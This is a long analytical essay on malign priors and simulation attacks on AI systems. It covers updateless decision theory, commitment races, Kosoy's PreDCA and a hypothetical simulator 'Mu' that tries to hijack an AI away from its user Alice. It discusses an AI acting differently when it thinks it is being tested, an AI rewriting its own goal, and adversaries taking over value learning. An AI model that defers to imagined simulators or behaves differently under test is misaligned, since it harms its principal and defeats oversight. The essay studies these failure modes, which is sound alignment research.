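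Giving weight only to the unsimulated world also has a moral drawback. If Mu simulates Alice in enough detail for her to have experiences, an AI following this rule would be indifferent to her suffering in the copies. In the post about the Oracle, Matolcsi takes the opposite view. The post holds that joy and suffering on a simulated Earth are real and worth spending money on, and an AI that weights by stakes can share that view.

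The rule would also make an AI harder to test. Developers test AIs in artificial environments, and an AI that gave simulated runs no weight would have no reason to behave the same way in a test as outside it. It might still behave well if it couldn't tell the difference, but AIs often can. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* cites the evaluator METR's finding that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach as a result.

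### Which worlds count as simulated?

Either version of the rule needs a definition of "simulated" that works inside the AI's own model of the world. A capable AI will mostly build that model itself, including its ontology, the list of the kinds of things it believes exist. The designers have to write the utility function without knowing what will be on that list. The list may contain no item that corresponds to "simulated world", or several that partly do.

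The obvious definition of a simulated world, one that a computer in another world is computing, does not cover every world that simulators could control. Matolcsi's simulators could let life evolve on a real planet and might surround it with fake stars. An AI built there would run on an ordinary computer made by flesh-and-blood people, and no part of its world would be computed. The definition would place that AI in base reality, even though the simulators would control everything it sees in the sky and could intervene whenever they liked.

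The designers could instead count a world as simulated if an outside agent can control what the AI observes there. This definition covers the planet with the fake stars, but it may also cover Alice's office, because the hosting company can rewrite the AI's inputs. To exclude the hosting company, the designers would have to define "outside", which returns them to the question of which world is real.

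They might also give the AI a list of signs for recognising reality. The supplement suggests that reality would be large enough to explain how the AI came to exist, contain far more computing power than the AI needs, and have laws simple enough to look like those of a whole world. These signs would distinguish Alice's office from a video game but not from the planet with the fake stars, and the supplement concedes that a superintelligence might still wonder about simulators beyond the physics it knows.

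Finnveden proposes treating "not in a simulation" as a fixed fact about the AI's environment. The proposal is part of a discussion of what optimal performance means for a predictive AI. Finnveden defines an optimal AI as one that gets the right answers in the world it is actually in. If that world is base reality, the optimal AI acts as if it is in base reality, and any AI that gives control to imagined simulators is making bad predictions. Finnveden rejects an alternative definition, in which an optimal AI gives each answer the probability it has across all the worlds that fit the AI's data, including simulated ones, because hostile simulators would then affect even an optimal AI's answers.

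For an AI trained on text, Finnveden also tries to say which worlds should count:

1. Choose a moment in the past, such as the formation of the Earth or the beginning of the internet.
2. Consider every course that history could have taken since then through quantum chance, weighted by its probability in quantum physics.
3. Keep the worlds that contain, in the year 2020, a model built like GPT-3 and trained on the same text.
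4. Judge the model by how well it predicts further text from those worlds.

The date in the third step is meant to exclude simulations. Without it, the set would include worlds where humanity's descendants simulate their ancestors. The date neatly excludes these future simulators without defining "simulation", but it wouldn't exclude Mu, which could run its copies in the same year that Alice's colleagues switch on their AI.

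### Objections to the fixed fact

A commenter on Finnveden's post found this unsatisfying. By assumption, an AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation. To ensure that it acts as if it is unsimulated when that is true, designers would have to make it always assume so, and such an AI seems defective. The commenter added that designers shouldn't make an AI assume things they think might be false. In particular, the AI might be unable to make deals with distant civilisations, and it is too early to conclude that this would be harmless.

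Finnveden agreed that it would be inconvenient but didn't think it was fatal. An obedient superintelligence could scan people's brains, get through any dangerous period of competition, and then bring the people back with plenty of time to think about distant civilisations for themselves. Finnveden added that the definition doesn't always produce an AI that is certain it is unsimulated. A perfect imitation of Finnveden would assign some probability to being in a simulation, because the real Finnveden does.

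In a further reply, Finnveden argued that an AI with an infinite record of its world would eventually detect any simulator that interfered. It could never distinguish base reality from a perfect simulation in which nobody interferes, but only simulators that interfere matter. However, real AIs have finite records, as Finnveden acknowledged, and Mu can wait until the decision it cares about before interfering for the first time.

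Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, made much the same point in support of Finnveden. A predictor based on the universal prior would be safe with infinite data, but hostile simulators might take control after a finite amount, and what would have happened in the limit would then be irrelevant. Another commenter objected that "predict well" isn't a complete instruction until somebody chooses the prior. If the designers choose one that favours Mu, an AI that follows the instruction perfectly may still side with Mu.

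Much of this exchange was about whether to blame the goal or the training, a question that both Finnveden and the first commenter came to see as largely a matter of words. Alice's colleagues want an AI that acts as if it is in Alice's office when it is, and the proposal does describe that behaviour. But it doesn't tell them how to train such an AI, since the nine copies receive the same inputs and would act the same way. If the AI is certain because of a built-in assumption, the copies will make that assumption too and be wrong, but their mistake won't harm Alice.

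### If Alice's own world is simulated

Alice may be in a simulation herself. If a third civilisation is running her whole world, including Mu, then the AI we have been calling unsimulated is simulated too.

An AI that only suspects Alice's world is simulated would behave normally under a rule that scores simulated worlds at zero. It would put all its weight on the possibility that her world is real, however small that possibility was. But if it became certain that her world was simulated, it would see no value in anything it could do for her. Strong evidence short of certainty could also have odd effects. If the thank-you message appeared in the sky, the AI would go on acting as if the message were a hoax, because its choices would count only if that were true.

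The designers could avoid this by defining base reality as whatever world they are in. Then Alice's world counts even if it is a simulation. But "the world we are in", like "my sensors", refers to different things depending on who uses it, so if Mu has simulated the designers too, the copy's world also counts.

Finnveden is not very worried about malign simulators who control our whole world. They can make our AIs do whatever they like regardless of what we build, so there is little point in designing against them. That seems right for simulators willing to interfere directly. If the simulators only watch, we would still want the AI to serve the people in its world.

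Soares thinks that asking whether we are in a simulation is the wrong question. In a passage that Matolcsi quotes, he says that many copies of him exist across the multiverse and some of them are in simulations, so we are simulated to some degree. He thinks that degree is likely quite small compared with the degree to which we exist through ordinary physics. One reason he gives elsewhere is that our laws of physics are simple enough for a universe like ours to exist mostly in its own right, whereas a world like that of the video game Minecraft exists only because somebody built it.

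If simulation is a matter of degree, a utility function has to give the simulated instances some weight. If they make up 1% of the total, carrying on is worth 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 units, and Mu has to raise the stake in the copies to 99,000 units to match it. Matolcsi, who guesses that the simulated share is quite high, wanted to know why Soares thinks it is low.

There is no agreed way to measure the share. Counting fails if there are infinitely many instances of both kinds. A simplicity prior avoids that problem by giving more weight to moments with shorter descriptions, but Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that this measures how much a moment matters. People's experiences would matter slightly more once humanity had created the hottest object in the known universe, because their location could then be described more briefly by reference to that object.

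Wei Dai has changed position on how much simulated copies of a person matter. In 2010, Dai suggested that people should think of themselves as all of their copies at once. Depending on their preferences, they might then decide that the copy in base reality has by far the most important effects, and act mostly as if it were the only one. About fifteen years later, Dai wrote that this view seemed to have become conventional wisdom on the forum LessWrong, but that the simulated and unsimulated copies now seemed about equally important.

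Dai gave four reasons. There are probably universes with vastly more computing power than ours, and so more simulations than Dai had assumed. People might run simulations for many purposes besides studying their ancestors, such as trade, science, entertainment or altruism. Dai had also been lucky in life in ways that seemed more likely inside a simulation. And humanity looked likely to neglect important philosophical questions during the transition to advanced AI, which made influence over base reality seem less valuable. In practice this changed little, except that Dai now also writes with possible simulators in mind.

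Mu could much more easily influence an AI that shared Dai's later view. If the copies together matter as much as the unsimulated AI, the choice in our example already has 111 units at stake in each copy, and any further reward would decide it in Mu's favor. These calculations also assume that the AI knows its own values, so an AI that still has to learn from its principal what to value can't do them yet.

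## Choosing one policy for all copies: updateless decision theory

The ten runs in our example can't act differently from one another, so the AI could choose one policy for all ten instead of trying to work out which run it is. This is updateless choice. The AI picks the policy that looks best under its starting probabilities, without first updating them on what it has observed. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) is built on this idea. UDT makes the question "am I a copy?" irrelevant for an AI that already knows what it values, but it can strengthen Mu's attack on an AI that has to learn its values from its principal.

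### The best policy by the starting probabilities

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the optimal agent as the one whose policy, its mapping from observations to actions, has the highest expected utility by its prior beliefs. In symbols:

best policy = the π that maximises Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

The sum is over possible worlds w. P(w) is the starting probability of w, and U(w, π) is the utility of everything that happens in w if every run of the agent follows π. Observations never change P. They matter only because the policy can prescribe different actions for different observations.

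The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid up on tails. Suppose the coin has landed tails. An agent that updates on this sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. From the starting probabilities, a policy of paying is worth

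½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so UDT pays.

The two most common decision theories both refuse to pay. Causal decision theory counts what an action causes, and evidential decision theory counts what the action is evidence for. According to LessWrong, agents using either theory would have seen the value of agreeing if Omega had asked early enough, so they are inconsistent over time. They can still reach UDT's answer, because Omega has to simulate the agent to find out what it would do on tails, and an agent that suspects it is inside that simulation has a reason to pay.

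Dai's first version of UDT chose each action separately, so the agent sometimes failed to coordinate with itself. Suppose we show an agent the result of a coin toss and offer it $10 or $20, but pay nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. If the agent expects that it would have taken $10 after the other result, it does best by taking $10 now too. Dai's later version chooses the whole policy at once, so it always takes $20. The later version is the relevant one for ten runs that must act alike.

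### Why known values make the question disappear

Take the earlier stakes, 1,000 units in Alice's world and 1 unit in each copy. If all ten runs exist, the two policies are worth

carrying on: 1,000

obeying Mu: 9 × 1 = 9

The ratio is about 111 to 1, the same as under stakes weighting, but the calculation doesn't use the figure of 9/10. The AI adds up the outcomes in a world that contains all ten runs. *Another attempt to explain UDT* summarizes the idea as "You're all your copies at once." A single algorithm makes the choice, and all ten runs execute it.

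The AI also doesn't need to decide whether a 10% chance that Mu exists gives it a 9% or a 47% chance of being a copy. Carrying on is worth 1,000 whether or not Mu exists, and obeying is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

But the utility function now has to include some of what the probabilities used to. For example, it has to specify whether a benefit to nine identical copies counts nine times or once. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai notes that UDT turns rival approaches to such probabilities into different preferences, and asks whether that is right and where the preferences are supposed to come from.

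### The muman

An AI that serves a principal first has to learn the utility function that goes into the formula. In the discussion of Christiano's 2016 argument about the universal prior, a critic objected that UDT doesn't protect this step, because Mu can attack whatever process the AI uses to discover its values.

The critic's example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers a person's goals from their actions. Mu would lead the AI to think that the apparent human is really a "muman", which has Mu's values and pretends to be human only to take over the learning process.

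Suppose the AI thinks the typist is either a human typing what she wants or a muman typing exactly what that human would have typed. Both hypotheses predict every keystroke equally well, so the keystrokes never change the odds between them. If the AI starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the muman, it is still at 9 to 1 after a year of conversation. Asking the typist doesn't help, because a muman would also say it was human.

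Christiano agreed that UDT fixes only some of the problems. He replied that every credible proposal for recovering a utility function still relies on something like the universal prior. He thought the difficulty was probably enough, for now, to block attempts to analyse any AI formally.

Another participant couldn't see how Mu could influence an AI that doesn't look for it. On this view, Mu can interfere only with the learning of the copies it runs. If the AI's policy is to behave as if it is outside a simulation, the copies may learn false values, but the unsimulated AI learns the right ones from Alice.

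The reply works even better in our example. The copies receive the same keystrokes as the unsimulated AI, so a policy of assuming the typist is an ordinary human leads all ten runs to infer Alice's wishes.

The answer to this reply was that the AI needs a formal rule for setting simulation hypotheses aside, and nobody has a clear way to specify one. The participant accepted that they had overlooked this difficulty. Without such a rule, an updateless AI has to choose a policy while unsure whose wishes count, and the result depends on how it scores the policies.

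### What "my principal" means before the AI is located

UDT's utility function takes a description of a whole world and returns a number, so "satisfy whoever controls my sensors" can't go into it as it stands. In Kaplan's terms, the phrase has a character, a fixed rule for getting from a context to a content, but it has no content until a context is given. UDT evaluates policies from a standpoint that doesn't yet place the AI in any run, so there is no context and "my principal" refers to nothing. In the same way, "the chemist nearest here" on a leaflet doesn't refer to any shop while the leaflet is still at the printer's.

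The designer therefore has to replace the phrase with something that the formula can evaluate. There are at least two ways to do it.

**The single-judge rule** assumes that one utility function is correct and that the AI doesn't know which. The 9/10 becomes the probability that Mu's is correct. The correct function determines the value of the whole outcome, including what happens in Alice's world.

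**The run-by-run rule** identifies each run's principal, evaluates only that run's effects by that principal's judgment, and adds up the results using the runs' weights.

To compare them, suppose that Alice's and Mu's utilities use a common scale. This is a large assumption, and the numbers are only illustrative. An AI that can act freely in Alice's world can produce 1,000 units for whoever it serves and none for the other party. A copy can produce 1 unit for Mu and none for Alice.

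Under the single-judge rule, leaving out the few units inside the copies, the policies score

serve Alice: 0.1 × 1,000 = 100

serve Mu: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

Under the run-by-run rule, they score

serve Alice: 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100

serve Mu: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

| How the AI chooses | Serve Alice | Serve Mu |
|---|---|---|
| For its own run only, weighted by stakes | 100 | 0.9 |
| One policy for all runs, single-judge rule | 100 | 900 |
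| One policy for all runs, run-by-run rule | 100 | 0.9 |

The first row shows that UDT makes the attack about a thousand times stronger under the single-judge rule. An AI that chooses only for its own run reasons that if Mu is its principal, it must be a copy. A copy can do very little for Mu, and this protects Alice. An updateless AI knows that its choice also determines what the unsimulated AI does. If Mu's wishes are the ones that count, the AI can give Mu all of Alice's world, and it scores well under the single-judge rule for doing so.

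The run-by-run rule restores the protection, because Mu never gets to judge what happens in Alice's office.

### What the run-by-run rule needs

The rule has to assign effects to runs, which is not how UDT normally counts consequences. As described on LessWrong, UDT treats consequences the way evidential decision theory does. If one run serves Mu, all ten do, so what happens in Alice's world is in that sense a consequence of each copy's choice. If the rule counts consequences that way, Mu judges Alice's world nine times, and serving Mu is worth 900 again. To get 0.9, the designer has to count only what each run physically causes.

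Mu can still influence the AI even if only the physical effects of a choice count. Suppose Mu sets up each copy so that, unless the copy obeys, a machine destroys something that Mu values at 200 units. The copy's choice causes the destruction, and Mu judges how bad it is. Serving Alice now scores 100 − 0.9 × 200 = −80, and serving Mu still scores 0.9. If the AI gives in to this threat, Mu loses almost nothing. A designer could try to exclude effects that a principal has arranged in order to influence the AI, but that would need a definition too.

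The rule also has to compare different people's utilities. A utility function still represents the same preferences if we multiply all its numbers by ten, so preferences alone don't determine how many of Mu's units equal one of Alice's. If we multiply Mu's utilities by a little over 111, the run-by-run rule favours Mu, and if we divide them by more than 9, even the single-judge rule favours Alice.

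A designer could rescale the utilities so that everyone's range from 0 to 1, but the result depends on which outcomes define 0 and 1. If they are the worst and best that a principal's *own run* can do, Alice's 1,000 units and Mu's 1 unit both become 1. Serving Alice then scores 0.1 and serving Mu scores 0.9, because a trivial simulation counts as much as the real world. If 0 and 1 are instead the worst and best that all ten runs together could do for that principal, each copy accounts for only about a thousandth of Mu's range. Serving Alice then scores 0.1 and serving Mu about 0.0009. A designer who doesn't consider Mu could easily choose the first scale by mistake.

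### Values that depend on who holds them

"Serve my principal" is an indexical value, one that gives different copies of the same agent different goals. Dai lists such values first among the problems that UDT exposed. They are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with them would want to change itself to get rid of them. UDT avoids the problem only by requiring a utility function that can't express indexical values. The function may give more weight to what happens to one copy than to another, but the weights can't depend on what a copy observes.

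Suppose Alice's AI learns that engineers will duplicate it tonight and install the duplicate in Bob's office. Its principal today is Alice, so it wants both AIs to serve her tomorrow. But tomorrow the duplicate will look for whoever controls its own sensors, and find Bob. If the AI can edit its own goal tonight, it has a reason to replace "my principal" with "Alice".

A sensor anchor can thus give a capable AI a motive to remove it. That might be harmless or even helpful if the AI replaces the anchor with the name of the right principal. But if the AI does this while it thinks Mu is probably the source of its keystrokes, it may name Mu, and no later evidence would then correct the mistake.

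Dai thinks people seem to have indexical values and considers what to do about them an open problem. In the comments, Kosoy argues that disagreement between copies is like disagreement between a person's present and future selves. Humans may have such conflicts, Kosoy says, but rational agents should be able to resolve them through internal negotiation and arrive at one coherent set of aims. Kosoy thinks it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and therefore irrational not to.

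This may be right about a selfish person who faces duplication. It is less attractive when the copies serve different principals, because nine of the ten parties to the negotiation would represent Mu. Alice didn't agree to share her AI with whoever can make the most copies of it. The AI can also object that it has no reason to honor a commitment nobody made.

Selfishness raises a similar problem. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, Matolcsi admits to having no good answers for people who want to be selfish, and suspects that the ordinary notion of selfishness isn't coherent. An AI with a sensor anchor isn't selfish, but "my principal" has the same structure as "my own happiness", so it fails in the same way.

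### Refusing on principle

Perhaps the AI can avoid this problem by never yielding to simulators. Mu runs the copies only because it expects to influence the unsimulated AI. If the AI would never yield, Mu gains nothing by running copies, so it won't run any. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* made this reply and suspected that malign priors are more a problem of decision theory than of belief.

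The commenter's version compares the probability of base reality with the probability that a simulator has produced all the AI's observations in order to influence it. The second probability depends on how the AI uses it. If the AI takes no account of the simulation, the simulator has no motive to run it, and the second probability falls to zero.

With our numbers, the reply does well even under the single-judge rule, which earlier favoured Mu. Suppose Mu runs nine copies if the AI would yield and none if it wouldn't. Yielding scores 900, as before. If the AI never yields, the only run is the one in Alice's office, so its principal is certainly Alice, and serving her scores 1,000.

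The margin is thin, though. Let r be the starting probability that simulators run nine copies whatever the AI does, for instance because they are curious or because they committed to it before considering the AI's policy. Refusing then scores

(1 − r) × 1,000 + r × 100 = 1,000 − 900r

and yielding still scores 900. Refusing is better only if r is below 1/9, or about 11%. (An AI with known values, or one using the run-by-run rule, should refuse at any value of r in our example, provided Mu doesn't raise the stakes in the copies.)

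Mu has a reason to make r high. If it can commit first to running the copies, the AI's refusal no longer prevents them, so each side would like to commit first and have the other adapt. Dai lists this problem, called commitment races, among the unsolved ones. The race doesn't depend on who acts earlier in time, because even agents that have never met can race to settle their own policy before working out what the other would do.

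Another commenter made the more basic objection that an AI needs a model of its situation to reason about simulators' incentives, and it gets that model from its prior, which the simulators may have influenced. In our example, r is part of that prior, and the AI can't measure r because Mu's planet is too far away to observe.

The commenter added that a bad prior doesn't seem bad to the AI that has it, because its contents just seem to be facts about how the world works. The AI's world model might start predicting that most available actions lead to disaster without representing a simulator at all, so the AI would never apply a policy of refusing simulators. To conclude that its beliefs were adversarial, the AI would have to rely on another belief.

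The first commenter replied that every decision theory needs a way to suppose that the agent had chosen differently, and that under the right account of such suppositions, the simulation would disappear. The commenter acknowledged that nobody has a satisfactory formal account, and the exchange ended without agreement. The no-incentive reply looks sound against a simulator that the AI can identify and whose motives it understands, but the AI still needs a good prior.

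### Evidence that arrives too late to count

An updateless AI can learn in the ordinary way. Suppose Alice wants the clinic's savings spent on either nurses or a scanner, and the AI doesn't know which. Its policy can be to ask her and do what she says. She then gets nurses in the worlds where she wants nurses and a scanner in the others. Her preferences in each world apply only to what happens there, so choosing the policy in advance doesn't make the outcome worse in any of them.

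Learning fails when the AI's actions after an observation affect outcomes under a hypothesis that the observation has ruled out. The decision theorist Abram Demski examines this in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* with a longer version of counterfactual mugging. Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. UDT keeps paying forever, because the comparison that favoured paying once is the same every week. Demski suggests that by the hundredth week many people would begin to feel foolish for making sacrifices for a world that never existed.

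In Demski's second example, an agent initially thinks it is equally likely to end up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards richly reward any agent whose policy is to update in the usual way. If the reward is large enough, UDT adopts that policy and so refuses counterfactual muggings on Earth, even though the lizards don't exist there. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, but a broad prior contains many worlds like Lizard World. Demski concludes that UDT with a broad prior will probably not learn.

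Mu's simulation is a Lizard World for Alice's AI. Suppose the AI knows that Mu would stop every simulated copy after a year. An AI that updates and is still running on the first day of the second year would be certain that it is in Alice's office. Under the single-judge rule, an updateless AI still gives Mu's utility function a weight of 0.9, so it keeps serving Mu even though it now knows it is running on Alice's machine. Under the run-by-run rule, it serves Alice, because only her run lasts into the second year.

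Demski proposes a remedy called Eventual Learning. At any moment, the agent applies UDT to the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything up to some earlier point, and that point keeps moving forward. The agent can stay updateless about recent events, but it eventually updates on every fact. With a delay of a year, Alice's AI would work for Mu during the second year and for Alice from the third. This is better than serving Mu permanently, but a powerful AI might take irreversible actions in a year.

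Demski offers this more as a way to show what is wrong with UDT than as a true standard of rationality. One objection is that an agent that updates has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't, and that an agent that ignores other branches is ignoring something that is a good reason according to its own prior. Demski replies that nobody has proved that UDT agents would keep their own decision theory, and that a reason supplied by the prior is only as good as the prior. We assume that Omega's coin is fair when we state the puzzle, but a real agent has to find out what problem it faces.

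Demski also suggests a way to stop Lizard Worlds from demanding too much. The hypotheses could bargain, with none able to win simply by having a large weight. In our example, suppose each principal keeps what its own run can do unless both gain from a deal. Mu wants Alice's world but offers her nothing for it, so there is no deal and Alice keeps her AI. This is roughly the result of the run-by-run rule, without having to compare units. But bargaining also assumes that effects belong to runs, and Mu could still offer Alice something. Demski calls the idea hand-wavy and lists finding a sensible version of it as an open problem.

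In the part of the argument most relevant to a designer, Demski imagines that we know the correct human utility function and can build a UDT agent, but still have to choose its prior. A very broad prior would make the agent sacrifice human interests to worlds that humans don't believe in, so we would like to give it our own prior, which we can't write down exactly. Suppose we have narrowed it to two candidates, and one would lead to catastrophe by the standard of the other, even if the AI treated them as equally likely. A superintelligent AI could work out which candidate is right. Surely it should then act on the answer and stop compromising with the wrong candidate, so it should be updateful about the correct prior even if it is updateless about coin tosses.

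The same reasoning seems to apply to the identity of the principal. If the AI can find out that it works for Alice, its designers want Mu to have no influence once it does. But an AI that drops its other candidates gives up the consistency that made UDT attractive.

### How long to keep updating

Cole Wyeth would favour updating here. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025) describes a UDT agent as sacrificing value in our universe to benefit universes that its designers know are not ours. Wyeth calls this an alignment failure even if the agent is strong enough to absorb the loss, because the agent's odd starting beliefs keep affecting its choices and people are worse off as a result. On this view, designers should build agents that update at least until the agents are smarter and know more than we do.

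*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, also by Wyeth, asks how far back an updateless agent's commitments should reach. Wyeth spent a week talking to many of the theory's supporters and found no agreement. In the strongest view, the commitments reach back to before the agent existed, when it would have known nothing about the universe. Some versions are updateless about mathematics too, so an agent could follow a bad strategy forever because of one mathematical error. Wyeth expects agents with reasonable priors to normally come to agree as evidence accumulates, but updatelessness removes that correction and makes an early mistake permanent.

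Wyeth's alternative is to let the agent start from a fairly recent set of beliefs and use everything it currently knows when it chooses its commitments. To reduce the risk that the agent locks in a policy too early, the designers could prevent it from modifying itself until it reaches roughly human level, or try to build it so that it doesn't want to modify itself.

For Alice's AI, this would mean updating normally until it has learned whom it serves, and only then committing to one policy for all situations. Serving Alice would then be a fixed goal, and the calculation for known values would apply. But Mu's copies match the unsimulated AI during this early period. While the AI is still working out who its principal is, it has to answer the question that UDT was supposed to make irrelevant, and by equal counting the odds are still 9 to 1 in favour of Mu.

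## Excluding simulation hypotheses and limiting the damage they do

An AI that starts at 9 to 1 in favour of Mu might still serve Alice if its designers change how it arrives at those odds. Kosoy's work is the most developed attempt to do this. Designers can also limit the harm the AI can do without changing its beliefs, using measures as simple as a switch on Alice's desk.

### Describing the world from nobody's viewpoint

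Kosoy explained in the April 2022 podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that simulation hypotheses get much of their advantage from the way an ordinary learning agent describes the world. The agent has to predict its own inputs, so it needs bridge rules as well as the laws of physics. Bridge rules translate from particles or fields to the pixels of the agent's camera. They account for much of the length of the true description in Christiano's argument, and Kosoy suggests that a simulator might save 100 bits by offering simpler ones.

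Bridge rules also distort smaller judgments. Suppose someone throws a towel over the AI's camera. The hypothesis that a constant of physics changes whenever every pixel goes black takes only a few extra bits to specify, because "every pixel is black" is a simple event from the AI's point of view. A physicist would dismiss it, since physics gives no special role to one camera. The hypothesis that everything changes when the word *approve* arrives takes few extra bits for the same reason, and a simulator needs hypotheses of this kind.

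In Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism, each hypothesis describes the whole universe from outside, without bridge rules. The AI searches that description for places where its own source code is running, and should expect to observe the inputs that reach the code there. If the code runs nowhere, the AI can more or less ignore the hypothesis.

The search requires a way to tell which programs a universe runs. The bridge transform does this by checking whether the physical world would differ if a program had given a different output. Suppose a program prints 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit with probability 90% if it prints 1 and 10% if it prints 0. The two cases overlap by 20%, because either way there is at least a 10% chance of a lit lamp and a 10% chance of a dark one. The transform therefore caps the probability that the universe isn't running the program at 20%. If the output made no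 difference to the lamp, the cap would rise to 100%, but the program might still be running, because a closer look at the universe could reveal some other trace of it.

The test works only if the AI treats the program's output as uncertain. An agent that is certain about 2 + 2 can't suppose that the answer is 5 and see what would change. This is why the theory is "infra-Bayesian", meaning that its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, rather like Weatherson's, and the AI picks the policy that does best in the worst case.

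Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, objects that the transform detects whether the universe contains information about a program's output, rather than whether the universe runs the program. Kosoy acknowledges this. For example, if one program looks for a contradiction in a formal system and another tries to show the system is consistent, they can't both succeed. So even if the universe runs only one of them, supposing a different output for the other would change the universe. Mu might therefore count as running Alice's AI when it has only predicted what the AI will do. Soto thinks fixing this would take a theoretical breakthrough, because the problem follows so naturally from the framework.

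### Ten runs of one program

Physicalism helps most against simulators in other universes, which can no longer gain by offering simpler bridge rules. But Mu lives in Alice's universe, so a single hypothesis describes both her office and Mu's planet, and the AI finds its code running in both places.

Soto points out that the theory also gives no well-defined number of times that a universe runs a particular computation, and regards this as a worrying sign. But it helps Alice, because if the universe simply does or doesn't run the AI on these keystrokes, nine copies count no more than one, and the figure of 9/10 has no basis.

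The AI still has to work out who its user is in a universe that contains both Alice and Mu, and Kosoy's rules give an odd result. A precursor has to be able to stop the AI's program from running at all. If Mu types to its copies, Alice can't do that, because the copies would run without her. Mu can't do it either, because the AI in Alice's office would run without Mu. So neither is a precursor, and the hypothesis has no user. If we relax the test and ask who could have stopped at least one run, both qualify and there are two users. Kosoy's 2023 version of the protocol has the AI discard the hypothesis in either case. (If Mu instead simulates Alice faithfully from before she switches on the AI, the two Alices are the same program. That program could have stopped every run, so the hypothesis survives with Alice as the user.)

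The AI would therefore reject a true description of its universe and be left with false ones. One of these contains Alice but not Mu, and is harmless to her. In another, Mu is the only user because Alice doesn't exist, so the AI still needs a way to reject that description.

### Discarding hypotheses with suspicious precursors

PreDCA, the protocol that Kosoy built on this theory, stands for "Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance". In its original form, it works like this:

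1. For each hypothesis, find the agents that are precursors of the AI.
2. Check whether any of them is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.
3. If there is one, discard the hypothesis as a probable hostile simulation.
4. In the remaining hypotheses, work out which precursors are human.
5. Infer what those humans want and act on a combination of their wishes.

In the hypothesis with no Alice, Mu is a precursor because it could have chosen not to run the program. Mu is not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, so the third step removes the hypothesis.

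Kosoy envisaged a rough classifier that would sort precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant. It could use an agent's intelligence and computing power, a crude model of the human brain, and what people know about existing AIs. It would only have to recognise enough hostile simulators to cover most of the probability.

Whether removing most of Mu's weight is enough depends on the starting odds. If the AI starts at 9 to 1 in favour of Mu and the classifier removes 99% of Mu's weight, the odds fall to 0.09 to 1, a probability of about 8%. But if the prior favours each copy by 10 bits, the odds start at 9,216 to 1, and the same classifier leaves them at 92 to 1. Against an advantage of 100 bits, it would be practically useless. So the classifier can't replace physicalism, which has to remove the large advantages first.

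Soto doubts that a model of human cognition would help much, because attackers can resemble humans as closely as the AI's hypotheses allow. The classifier could also wrongly pass a hypothesis in which Alice's descendants simulate her office, since every precursor may be human.

In later versions, Kosoy has the AI look for a single user, and has renamed the protocol twice (it is now "Computational Superimitation"). *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as "currently informal". In the simplest version there, the AI scores a policy by adding up its value under all remaining hypotheses, as judged by each hypothesis's own user. A Mu hypothesis that isn't excluded therefore gets influence in proportion to its probability and to how much Mu has at stake. In an optional step, all the possible users bargain, so that the AI can make deals with distant agents. Mu could be one of the users bargaining.

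In its original form, the underlying theory could also never treat a universe as worse for running an additional computation, so an AI built on it couldn't have objected to Mu simulating someone in pain. Kosoy has since proposed a modification that removes this restriction, and a note added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the solution "seemingly satisfactory".

### If the AI is fooled, Alice should be too

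Kosoy later suggested that the AI might not need a filter. Distant agents would have more reason to target the AI than to target its user, so the two can disagree about whether they are simulated, as the Oracle and the farmer do in Matolcsi's story.

In the interview with Filan, Kosoy calls this a failure of Aumann agreement. Robert Aumann proved that two people who share a prior can't knowingly disagree about a probability if each one's estimate is common knowledge between them. Agents that rely on bridge rules don't really share a prior, because each agent's prior concerns its own inputs. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents would satisfy a similar theorem. Two of them would converge on compatible beliefs, however complicated the translation between their viewpoints, under these conditions:

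1. They inhabit the same physical universe.
2. They have a sufficiently tight causal relationship, in which each can see what the other sees.
3. Neither has a privileged location in the universe.
4. They start from similar or compatible priors.
5. They have similar utility functions. (Kosoy isn't sure that this one is necessary.)

Suppose the AI finds it plausible that Mu is simulating it. To keep fooling the AI indefinitely, the simulation has to include an Alice who responds sensibly to whatever the AI prints, and Kosoy argues that this takes a detailed simulation of her. The hypothesis then also explains Alice's observations, so she should find it plausible too. If this is right, every hypothesis the AI ends up with contains Alice in a causal loop that identifies her as the user, so the AI would work for her even if it came to believe it was in a simulation.

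Even if the conjecture holds, the AI and its user could agree on something false. Kosoy has considered the possibility that humans aren't physicalists, and sketched an AI that treats its user's viewpoint as privileged. Such an AI could come to believe a simulation hypothesis that a physicalist would think unlikely. Kosoy doesn't count this as an alignment problem, since the user would find the same hypothesis compelling. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* likewise defines an aligned AI as one that pursues the user's goals according to the user's beliefs. That seems a reasonable standard for judging a sensor anchor, which is meant to keep the AI on Alice's side, but meeting it doesn't protect her from a mistake that she and the AI share.

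Kosoy names two difficulties. Mu might simulate Alice too coarsely for her to register as an agent, and the fifth condition may make the argument circular. The AI is supposed to learn Alice's utility function by first reaching the right beliefs about her. If the theorem guarantees those beliefs only to agents who already share her utility function, it may be "a useless tautology". Kosoy hopes the circularity can be resolved as it is for FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When two FairBots play each other, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

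The word "indefinitely" is another weak point, because an imitation of Alice that takes little computation only has to last until the AI makes an irreversible decision. The second condition is also doubtful in practice. Alice can read what the AI prints, but she will never see most of its evidence if it has studied millions of documents.

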